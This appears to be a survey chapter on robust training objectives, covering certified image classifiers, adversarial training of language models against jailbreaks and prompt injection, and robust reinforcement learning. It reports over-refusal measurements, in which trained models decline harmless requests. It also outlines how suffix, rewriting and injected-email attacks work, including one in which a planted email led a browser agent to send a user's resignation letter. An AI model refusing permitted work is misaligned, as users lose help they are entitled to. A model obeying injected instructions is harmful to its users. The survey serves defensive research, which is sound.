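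Ideally the penalty would be the largest squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features on any allowed perturbation. That maximum is as hard to compute as L*, so De Palma's method, CC-Dist, again blends two estimates. For each feature, it mixes the value under attack with each end of the IBP range, using the same α as in the main loss, and penalises whichever mixture is further from the teacher's value.

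The figures below are averages over six training runs.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard, % | Verified, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 34.89 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 27.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 26.45 |

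All the differences fall outside the confidence intervals except the one in verified accuracy at 8/255. The improvement at small radii is modest, but it occurs in both measures at once, which changing α usually can't achieve.

The teachers are almost impossible to verify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, one teacher had 88.2% standard accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tried. Its student had 81.6% standard accuracy and 70.7% under attack, with 64.4% certified. The student did slightly worse under attack, and its main advantage was that the verifier could certify far more of its results. Whether that is worth losing nearly 7 points of standard accuracy depends on how much a developer distrusts attacks as a test of robustness.

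Melis and colleagues keep the teacher out of the certified term. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student under attack) + α × certified loss,

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. The first term replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP. With ordinary labels, the adversarial loss approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit. With a teacher that gives 90% to one class and 5% to another, the best margin between them is log(0.90/0.05), about 2.9, and the student gains nothing by exceeding it. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gives a smoother objective.

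The student has to be trained on attacked images for distillation to work. In a test without the certified term, a student that copied the teacher's predictions only on clean images had 30.7% accuracy under attack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.4%. A student trained on the first term of AD-CERT, which uses attacked images, had 73.6%.

AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist's published figures are 81.55% and 64.60%, so AD-CERT's standard accuracy is more than 2 points lower and its verified accuracy half a point higher. When Melis and colleagues retrained both methods with the same teacher and software, CC-Dist's verified accuracy was 59.80%, 5.4 points behind AD-CERT's, but they used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist's better published result suggests that much of this gap comes from tuning, as Melis and colleagues partly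 acknowledge.

The same caution applies to AD-CERT's lead over methods without a teacher. Its verified accuracy at 2/255 was 0.7 points higher than an earlier benchmark's result for MTL-IBP, but Kaulen and colleagues' search had already found better settings for MTL-IBP than that benchmark used. De Palma's comparison with CC-IBP is more convincing because it ran both methods more than once and reported the variation between runs. Neither kind of distillation has improved verified accuracy much at 8/255, where AD-CERT's 35.84% is less than a point above IBP alone.

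## Adversarial training of language models with a term for usefulness

Unlike an image classifier, which has to pick one of its labels, a language model can decline any request, so it can easily satisfy a worst-case objective by refusing. Developers who train on attacks usually add an average-case term, computed on ordinary requests, that penalizes refusal.

### Why refusing everything minimises the adversarial loss

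Most of the methods below build on a loss from R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 together with HarmBench. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a safe response y and a harmful response ŷ. An attack changes the prompt to some x′ that makes ŷ more likely, and the loss is

−log p(y|x′) + log p(ŷ|x′).

The first part, the toward loss, falls as the safe response becomes more likely, and the second, the away loss, falls as the harmful response becomes less likely.

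*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) always uses the same safe response, "Sorry, I can't do that". A model that gives this response to every prompt has a toward loss of zero, and no attack can raise it because the response doesn't depend on the prompt. A model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones has to base its response on the prompt, which an attacker can change. The loss includes no harmless prompts, so refusing them doesn't increase it.

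The away loss adds to the problem because it has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of a harmful response from e⁻⁵⁰ to e⁻¹⁰⁰ lowers the loss by 50, though no user would notice the difference. In preliminary runs, Xhonneux and colleagues saw the away loss dominate training, and the models that reduced it most generally stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore cut its gradient to a thousandth of its size once the loss falls below −5.

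R2D2 has a third term, the ordinary training loss on everyday conversations, so a model that refuses to explain how to bake a cake has a high loss on that example. Mazeika and colleagues found they needed this term to stop the model from refusing everything.

### CAT and CAPO

Searching for attacks made of real words is slow. R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the network to compute one adversarial example. Xhonneux and colleagues need only 20 because they perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They take ten gradient steps to find a damaging perturbation that moves each token's embedding only a small distance, much as PGD does for images. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text.

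Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

½ × toward loss + ½ × away loss + loss on ordinary conversations,

and uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

Their second method, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It adapts a variant of DPO and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log[p(y|x′)/p₀(y|x)] − log[p(ŷ|x′)/p₀(ŷ|x)]

and p₀ is the original model, which sees the prompt without the attack. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. At that point, the odds of the safe response over the harmful one are e², or about 7.4, times what they were in the original model. Going further raises the loss again, so CAPO has a stopping point that the away loss lacks.

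Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this keeps the model close to the original and so prevents collapse into refusal. But the protection is indirect, because only harmful prompts enter the loss. A model could reach the target on those prompts and still respond to ordinary requests very differently from the original.

They tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and 40 harmless ones. In the table, a suffix attack appends a computed string of tokens to the request, and a rewriting attack uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly until it works.

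| Model | Harmless requests answered, % | Suffix attack success, % | Rewriting attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

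Training on perturbed embeddings clearly protects against real suffixes, which the models never saw in training. It protects much less reliably against rewriting, and CAT barely helped on Mistral-7B. Including a usefulness term also does not guarantee a useful model. On Phi-3-mini, the model trained with CAT refused about a third of harmless requests despite this term, and CAPO, which has no such term, did better on every measure in the table.

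The gains come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma-2B without them, suffix attack success fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points with even a single-step perturbation.

### Other choices for the two terms

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) at four points. They expect concepts to be more abstract there, so that one perturbation can stand in for many different prompts.

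They tried two average-case terms. For Llama-2, they alternated adversarial steps with training on ordinary conversations. For Llama-3, they penalised the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on those conversations. The penalty generally worked better. On Llama-3-8B, a rewriting attack succeeded 3.3% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 14.3% after refusal training without perturbations. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was lower, at 61.3% rather than 63.9%.

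Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model with two losses and without searching for attacks. One loss changes the model's internal representations of harmful text so that the model can't continue producing that text. The other, the retain loss, keeps the representations of ordinary text as they were. Both losses are averages, so protection against worst cases depends on the assumption that successful attacks all lead to similar internal states.

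Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, use an explicit mixing weight:

0.2 × safety loss + 0.8 × loss on ordinary instructions.

The DOOR safety loss trains the model to refuse even after the opening of a harmful response, and it also makes harmful responses less likely. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that supply such an opening succeeded 5.5% of the time against DOOR and 33.8% against a released circuit-breaker model. Attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded 48.9% of the time against DOOR, 21.3% against the circuit-breaker model and 52.1% against the original model. DOOR therefore gave little protection against a kind of attack it had not trained on.

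*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of attack. In about half the batches, it replaces the harmful request with a persuasive rewording and then perturbs the embeddings as CAT does. The loss on ordinary conversations is unchanged from CAT, so MixAT's mixing parameter changes which attacks the model is trained against but not the weight on usefulness.

| Method | Worst-case term | Average-case term |
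|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Loss under suffixes found by search | Loss on ordinary conversations |
| CAT | Loss under perturbed embeddings | Loss on ordinary conversations |
| CAPO | Preference loss under perturbed embeddings | None, apart from the comparison with the original model |
| Latent adversarial training | Loss under perturbed activations | Loss on ordinary conversations, or divergence from the original model on them |
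| Circuit breakers | Changed representations of harmful text, without an attack | Unchanged representations of ordinary text |
| DOOR | Refusal after a harmful opening, and less likely harmful responses | Loss on ordinary instructions |
| MixAT | Loss under perturbed embeddings of plain or reworded requests | Loss on ordinary conversations |

### How over-refusal goes unnoticed

Standard tests of knowledge can miss over-refusal completely. They usually present questions without the chat formatting that marks a user's message, and many only compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers. The R2D2 model scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3 of Zephyr-7B, a comparable model without the defence, but it answered only 42.5% of Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 harmless requests. When they gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, Zephyr refused none, its CAT version refused 217 and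 the R2D2 model refused 308.

The 40 requests copy the grammar of the HarmBench prompts because R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests based on their style. It would refuse a blunt instruction to tell a story but comply with a polite request for one. It also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

XSTest is a harder test because its 250 harmless requests sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer. Dékány and colleagues ran both tests and also tried seven kinds of harmful request, including plain ones. The "any attack" columns give the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of the seven kinds succeeded. All figures are percentages.

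| Training | Zephyr-7B, 40 harmless answered | Zephyr-7B, XSTest answered | Zephyr-7B, any attack | Llama-3-8B, 40 harmless answered | Llama-3-8B, XSTest answered | Llama-3-8B, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| CAT | 97.5 | 50.8 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| Latent | 95.0 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 100 | 63.6 | 40.0 |
| Rewordings only | 97.5 | 94.0 | 77.5 | 100 | 84.4 | 70.0 |
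| MixAT | 97.5 | 74.0 | 15.0 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 92.5 | 56.4 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 47.6 | 15.0 |

Zephyr trained with CAT seems to stay useful on the easy test, but it refuses half of the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous. The released latent model for Llama-3 shows the same pattern, with a perfect score on the easy test and 63.6% on XSTest. MixAT is far more robust than the other methods and, on Zephyr, also does better than CAT on XSTest. But its Llama-3 version refuses 60% of the XSTest requests, which would be hard to accept in a general assistant.

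The "any attack" measure is also much closer to a worst case than an average over attacks is. CAT on Zephyr stopped most attacks of most kinds, but at least one attack succeeded for 70% of the requests. MixAT trained on only one family of rewordings, but its gains transferred to several other natural-language attacks. Suffixes remained its weak point, with a 22.5% success rate on Llama-3. Adding suffixes to a tenth of the training mix cut this to 2.5% but raised the estimated cost of a run from about $8 to $64. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues prepared them all in advance on the original Llama-3, the "any attack" figure rose from 25% to 52.5%.

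MixAT's balance between robustness and usefulness can be adjusted after training with little compute. Training produces an addition to the original weights, which can be multiplied by a scaling factor. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, but over-refusal became severe above 1.

Over-refusal scores from different papers are hard to compare. Dékány and colleagues report that the original Llama-3-8B answers 98% of XSTest, while Zhao and colleagues report that it refuses 41%. Zhao and colleagues probably included XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse.

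### WARDEN

All these adversarial losses are plain averages over the attacked examples in a batch, so a prompt on which the model fails badly counts no more than one it handles well. WARDEN (May 2026), by Zhang and colleagues, replaces that average with the worst average that can be reached by reweighting the examples within a KL ball. This gives the usual log-sum-exp formula with temperature λ + κ, where λ is the multiplier on the divergence limit and κ is a small constant that keeps the temperature above zero. WARDEN keeps the base method's attack and optimiser. If the base method has a loss on ordinary conversations, WARDEN adds it with its usual weight.

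The program can either learn λ by gradient descent together with the model or find the best λ for each batch. The second method takes little compute because the adversarial term is convex in λ. The program checks the slope at λ = 0 and, if it is negative, uses bisection to find the point where the slope is zero.

Suppose a batch has eight attacked examples, seven with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3. A plain average gives the worst example 12.5% of the weight. A KL ball of radius 0.1 raises this to about 29%, with a temperature λ of about 1.9. If training later shrinks every loss tenfold, recomputing λ also lowers it tenfold and keeps the weight at 29%. If λ stayed fixed at 1.9, the worst example would get less than 14% of the weight, close to a plain average.

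Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT. The attack success rates below are averages over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, natural-language jailbreaks found by automated search, and suffix attacks. The harmless requests are the easy set of 40.

| Model and base method | Attack success, plain average | λ learned | λ recomputed | Harmless answered, plain average | λ learned | λ recomputed |
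|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |

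The largest gain was for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the base method was weakest. Recomputing λ cut attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. However, the base model complied with 27 of 40 harmful requests even without an attack, and WARDEN only reduced this to 13. CAT with an ordinary average had an attack success rate of 10.0% on the same model, so choosing a better base method helped more than reweighting a poor one.

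Two of the models answered far fewer harmless requests after training. No attacks succeeded against CAT on Llama-3-8B with a learned λ, but it answered only 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Its MMLU score fell by just 0.6 points, another sign that such tests reveal little about refusal. For CAPO on Zephyr-7B, recomputing λ nearly halved attack success but also cut the share of harmless requests answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Llama-3 result as the main exception but don't discuss the Zephyr result. CAPO has no loss on ordinary requests to counterbalance a stronger adversarial term, which may explain the Zephyr result. This can't explain the Llama-3 result, because CAT does have such a loss.

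Most of the other gains are too small to be sure of. Each attack used 40 requests, so one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Success rates for the human-written jailbreaks change in steps of half a point, which suggests several attempts per request. MixAT's improvement on Zephyr, from 1.25% to zero, comes from about one request in each of two attack types. A true success rate of about 7% could still produce no successes in 40 attempts. Retraining also adds noise. The released CAT model for Llama-3 had a 1.25% success rate and the copy Zhang and colleagues trained had 6.25%, a bigger difference than recomputing λ made.

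They also tested the settings on Mistral-7B with CAPO. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose at larger radii, probably because a few hard examples dominated each batch. With λ fixed at 5, attack success was 53.6%, worse than with the plain average. Learning λ from the same starting value gave 36.9%, and recomputing it gave 20.6%. These results support adjusting λ, but perhaps less strongly than they seem to. The learning rate for λ was only 0.001, so the learned value probably stayed near 5, and some of the 17-point gap between the fixed and learned versions may be due to chance.

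None of the four attack types uses a second language model to reword requests, and attacks that do so were CAT's main weakness on Mistral-7B. Reweighting can only emphasise attacks generated during training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing against very different ones.

### Attackers that train alongside the model

Another approach is to train a language model to write the attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender responds. The defender is rewarded for safe responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite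 reward.

This makes usefulness part of the worst-case objective, because the attacker also searches for harmless requests that the defender will wrongly refuse. CAT's usefulness term only averages over ordinary conversations. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The rewards did not protect the general quality of conversation, so Liu and colleagues can also mix in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier responses.

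If neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender's response to every prompt is provably safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so a defender that scored below zero on some prompt could gain by refusing instead. A model that refuses everything also meets this guarantee, so it does not ensure that the defender is useful. Training may also never reach a point where neither side can gain.

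In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use separate models for the attacker and defender, since a model that can write good attacks is arguably unsafe as a defender. They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

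On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame lowered attack success on a fixed set of HarmBench attacks from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. The model's scores on general tests stayed about the same or improved, except for a small drop on one. It answered 94.4% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, while the original model answered all of them.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B are more mixed. Attack success fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on WildJailbreak, while rising from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest. Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight, which fits XSTest but not WildJailbreak. The training data also came from WildJailbreak, so the model may have become more likely to refuse prompts written in that style.

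AdvGame trained only on readable attacks, and its protection carried over only in part to suffix attacks. When Paulus and colleagues ran new attacks against the finished Qwen model, rewriting attacks succeeded 7–10% of the time, down from 45–49%, and suffix attacks succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%.

Continuing to train the attacker made little difference on the fixed HarmBench attacks but cut attack success on WildJailbreak by about half. When the attacker learned only the required format, the success rate was 5.1% instead of 4.7% on HarmBench and 16.6% instead of 8.5% on WildJailbreak. Changing the judge had a larger effect. AdvGame's judge compares two responses and picks the better one. When it scored each response separately, the two rates rose to 14.1% and 30.8%.

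### Adversarial examples in production models

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both described using adversarial training in products to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. A model that ignored every instruction in an email would be safe but of little use, so safety and usefulness are in tension here too.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to prepare data for Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools, inserted attacks that had worked, and collected responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected one. The team kept these responses close to the model's usual output to limit loss of quality. They then added the examples to Gemini's general training mixture, and also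 used adversarial examples in reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better response. This shows that the finished model was good, but to tell whether the adversarial data harmed its other abilities, they would need to compare it with a model trained the same way without that data.

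The evaluation used three automated attack methods, adapted to the new model. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search with a language model | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewriting guided by a learned score | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
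| Search over random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 points. Protection against random tokens carried over fully to the calendar, but protection against the strongest natural-language attack hardly carried over. All three attack methods had also supplied training examples, so the table doesn't include a new kind of attack.

On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools absent from training. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested it only with these old attacks. They recommend adversarial training as one layer of defence among several. Adding a written warning to the prompt cut the 94.6% rate in the table to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone.

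OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) gives a similar account for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It describes an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning and can try versions of an attack in a simulator, seeing how the agent reasons and acts, before settling on one. The attacker found attacks that unfold over dozens of steps, including one in which a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

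OpenAI then trains the agent on these attacks, giving priority to the ones that currently succeed. Like WARDEN, this method puts more weight on cases where the model fails, but by choosing examples instead of changing the loss. OpenAI had already released a model trained this way to all Atlas users. OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years. It gave no figures for attack success or for how often the new agent ignores legitimate instructions.

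## Reinforcement learning against worst-case environments, observations and rewards

A policy trained in a simulator can fail because the real environment behaves differently, because someone tampers with its observations, or because its reward was wrong. Researchers have built a worst-case objective for each problem. A policy's actions determine which states it visits next, so a small disturbance early in an episode can grow, and the worst case is harder to compute than for a single image or prompt.

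### Robust Markov decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value v(s) of a state is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there on, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. The Bellman equation computes this value from the values of the possible next states:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. A robust Markov decision process replaces the known transition probabilities P with an ambiguity set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the matching equation. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, it is

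v(s) = max over π, min over P in the set, of Σ π(a|s) × { r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) }.

The maximum is now over ways of randomising among actions, since randomising can help against an adversary. A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 passes are enough to cut it tenfold.

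This equation lets the adversary pick the worst transitions separately in each state. The real problem has that form only if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities allowed in one state don't depend on those chosen in the others. A stricter version of rectangularity also lets the adversary choose separately for each action. With a rectangular set, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its "actions" are choices of transition probabilities, and the standard algorithms solve it. Without rectangularity, the equation still has a unique solution, but that solution need not be the value of an optimal policy. If a rectangular set is not convex, the best policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

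Rectangularity makes policies cautious because it permits combinations of disturbances that cannot occur together. Suppose a drone flies a route with two legs, and the wind blows from either the east or the west for the whole flight. An east wind adds a penalty of 10 on the first leg only, and a west wind adds 10 on the second leg only, so the true worst case is 10. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between legs, which raises the worst case to 20, so the robust policy chooses a sheltered route with a fixed penalty of 15. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that rectangularity rules out correlated perturbations of this kind.

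### The contamination backup

The simplest rectangular set is the contamination set. With probability 1 − δ the next state follows the nominal model P̃, the developer's best guess at the transitions, and with probability δ it could be any state at all. By the contamination identity, the worst expected next value is

(1 − δ) × Σ P̃(s′|s, a) v(s′) + δ × min over x of v(x).

This is a weighted sum of an average-case and a worst-case term, applied at every step. If the ordinary next value is 9, the worst state anywhere has value −50, and δ is 0.1, the blended value is 3.1.

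The program can easily learn the blend from experience, because it can replace the sum with the value of the one next state it observed. In Xu and colleagues' analysis of one algorithm, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs for contamination, and with the square of that number for sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance.

The worst state's value is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which action looks best. Robustness affects behaviour only through the factor 1 − δ on future values. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the robust policy is the best ordinary policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − δ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the discount factor drops to 0.891 and the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to about 9. The adversary can send the agent to the worst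 state from anywhere, so caution is pointless and the agent becomes shortsighted instead. A developer who wants a robot to keep away from a ledge needs an uncertainty set in which the danger depends on where the robot is.

### DR-SAC

A KL ball has this property, because it gives no probability to next states that the nominal model rules out. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, put a KL ball of radius δ around the transition probabilities of each state–action pair and train soft actor-critic (SAC) against the worst member. The robust backup is

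r + γ × max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E[exp(−v(s′)/β)] − βδ },

where E is the average under the nominal model and v includes SAC's bonus for randomness. This is the log-sum-exp formula for a KL ball with the signs reversed, because v measures reward where the earlier formula measured loss.

DR-SAC learns from a fixed dataset, which in a continuous environment rarely contains more than one next state for a given state and action. A single next state cannot give an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of an average, so Cui and colleagues train a generative model on the data and draw several next states from it. Each state–action pair also needs its own β, so they train one network to predict β for all pairs. Training with this network took less than 2% of the time needed when solving for each β separately, and the resulting policies were about as robust.

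Every algorithm trained on data from the unchanged environment and was then tested with altered physics or added noise. When engine power in LunarLander changed by 20%, DR-SAC averaged a reward of 240, while every rival fell below 180. With 30% less power, DR-SAC's reward was 9.8 times SAC's. LunarLander rewards can be negative, so a ratio that large probably means SAC's was close to zero. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 as the damping of one joint varied by up to 50%, while SAC's dropped below 5,950. That range includes the unchanged robot, so DR-SAC's reward was also above 6,300 under normal conditions. DR-SAC took 36 minutes to train on LunarLander, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for RFQI, an earlier robust method.

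RFQI did badly on two of the five tasks even without any shift or noise. Its non-robust counterpart did too, so the robust objective was probably not the cause. The tests used moderate shifts and random noise rather than the worst model in the KL ball, so they give little evidence of how DR-SAC would perform against a real adversary.

### Averaging over environments

Soft-robust objectives use no adversary. In the version Derman and colleagues proposed in 2018, the developer assigns a probability to each environment in the ambiguity set and maximises the average return across them. Robotics engineers do much the same in domain randomisation, where they randomly vary friction or mass between simulated episodes. The method does not need a rectangular set. For example, if the program draws one wind direction at the start of each flight and keeps it throughout, the drone never trains on a combination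 of wind directions that cannot happen.

Suppose the weather is calm on 80% of flights, with an east wind on 10% and a west wind on 10%. The direct route costs 2 on average and 10 at worst. A sheltered route that costs 8 in all weather is better in the worst case but much worse on average. In 2020, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik gave the worst environments extra weight by balancing the mean against a risk measure over environments. With a weight w on CVaR at level 0.2, the direct route scores (1 − w) × 2 + w × 10 = 2 + 8w, so the sheltered route wins only when w is above 0.75. Lobo and colleagues also proved that the combined objective is NP-hard to optimise, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

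### Attacked observations

An attacker who can alter a camera image or a GPS reading changes what the agent sees but not the true state. The agent then picks a poor action, which also affects later states. One defence is to train an attacking policy alongside the agent, but this needs many extra episodes. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, which estimates the damage without an attacker.

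It adds a second critic, Q_w, which predicts the return if an attacker perturbs every later observation by up to a fixed amount.

1. For a stored step from state s to s′, compute bounds on the policy network's output over all allowed perturbations of s′, using interval bound propagation or a similar method.
2. List the actions that fall within those bounds. The attacker can force no action outside this list.
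3. Set the critic's target to r + γ × the lowest Q_w(s′, a′) among the listed actions.

The list may include actions that no attack could actually force, so the estimate errs on the low side, like a certified loss. It comes from a trained network, however, and is not a guarantee. The policy then minimises

ordinary loss − κ × (average of Q_w over the policy's actions) + κ_reg × smoothness loss,

where the smoothness loss penalises a policy whose actions change when the observation is perturbed. It counts most in states where a wrong action would cost the most reward.

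The mixing weight κ starts at zero. On three simulated robots it rises linearly to 0.8, and on a fourth, Ant, exponentially to 0.5. In video games it stays at zero for the first two million steps, then rises to 0.5 over the next four million. The weight presumably starts at zero because the early bounds are too wide to be useful, as in certified training of classifiers.

The table compares WocaR-RL with ordinary PPO and with PA-ATLA, the strongest method that trains an attacker. "Worst" is the lowest average reward under random noise and four kinds of attack.

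| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst | PA-ATLA, no attack | PA-ATLA, worst | WocaR-RL, no attack | WocaR-RL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 6,289 | 3,840 | 6,032 | 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 160 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 3,616 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 804 | 4,178 | 2,248 | 4,156 | 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −2,580 | 5,469 | 2,986 | 5,596 | 3,164 |

With the blend, nominal reward fell by 15% on HalfCheetah, 7% on Walker2d and 2% on Ant, but rose on Hopper. WocaR-RL needed 2 million training steps on Hopper, compared with 5 million for PA-ATLA. WocaR-RL changes several things at once, so the table does not isolate the second critic's contribution, but Liang and colleagues report that the method still beat the attacker-trained ones on Hopper without the smoothness term.

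Protection was much weaker in some video games. In RoadRunner, WocaR-RL scored 44,156 without an attack, close to the ordinary agent's 45,527. A standard gradient attack reduced its score only to 38,720, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 8,239. That was still a large improvement on the ordinary agent, which scored 203 against the same attacker, but WocaR-RL lost more than four-fifths of its reward.

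### More risk aversion, then lower bounds

An agent can also become more robust to bad observations through general caution. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested how far this goes. They trained agents to maximise

(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)]

with β below zero. For small β this is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times its variance, so a more negative β means more risk aversion.

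One way to certify a trained agent is to add Gaussian noise to its observations, which limits how much a perturbation can change their distribution. The certificate takes the worst case over all distributions of episodes within a certain divergence of the unperturbed one. Finding this worst case reduces to a convex problem in two variables, and a confidence bound accounts for sampling error.

In LunarLander, risk-averse agents generally had higher certified bounds than the risk-neutral agent, particularly for large perturbations. The bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. This happened even when the bounds were on expected return, so training on a more cautious objective than the one being certified can help, up to a point. CartPole, a pole-balancing task, showed a similar pattern.

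A third task, in which a machine wears out through ten levels, suggests why. An early repair costs 2, and a forced repair at the last level costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk aversion lowers that threshold. A policy that repairs early is more likely to make the same decision when its wear reading is slightly wrong. If the threshold drops too far, the cost of needless repairs outweighs this benefit.

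The turning point of −0.8 is specific to these experiments, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which Li and colleagues normalised. Their derivation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They argue that the first observation influences everything later, but the certificate does not cover an attacker who can perturb the observation at every step, as attackers can in the WocaR-RL experiments.

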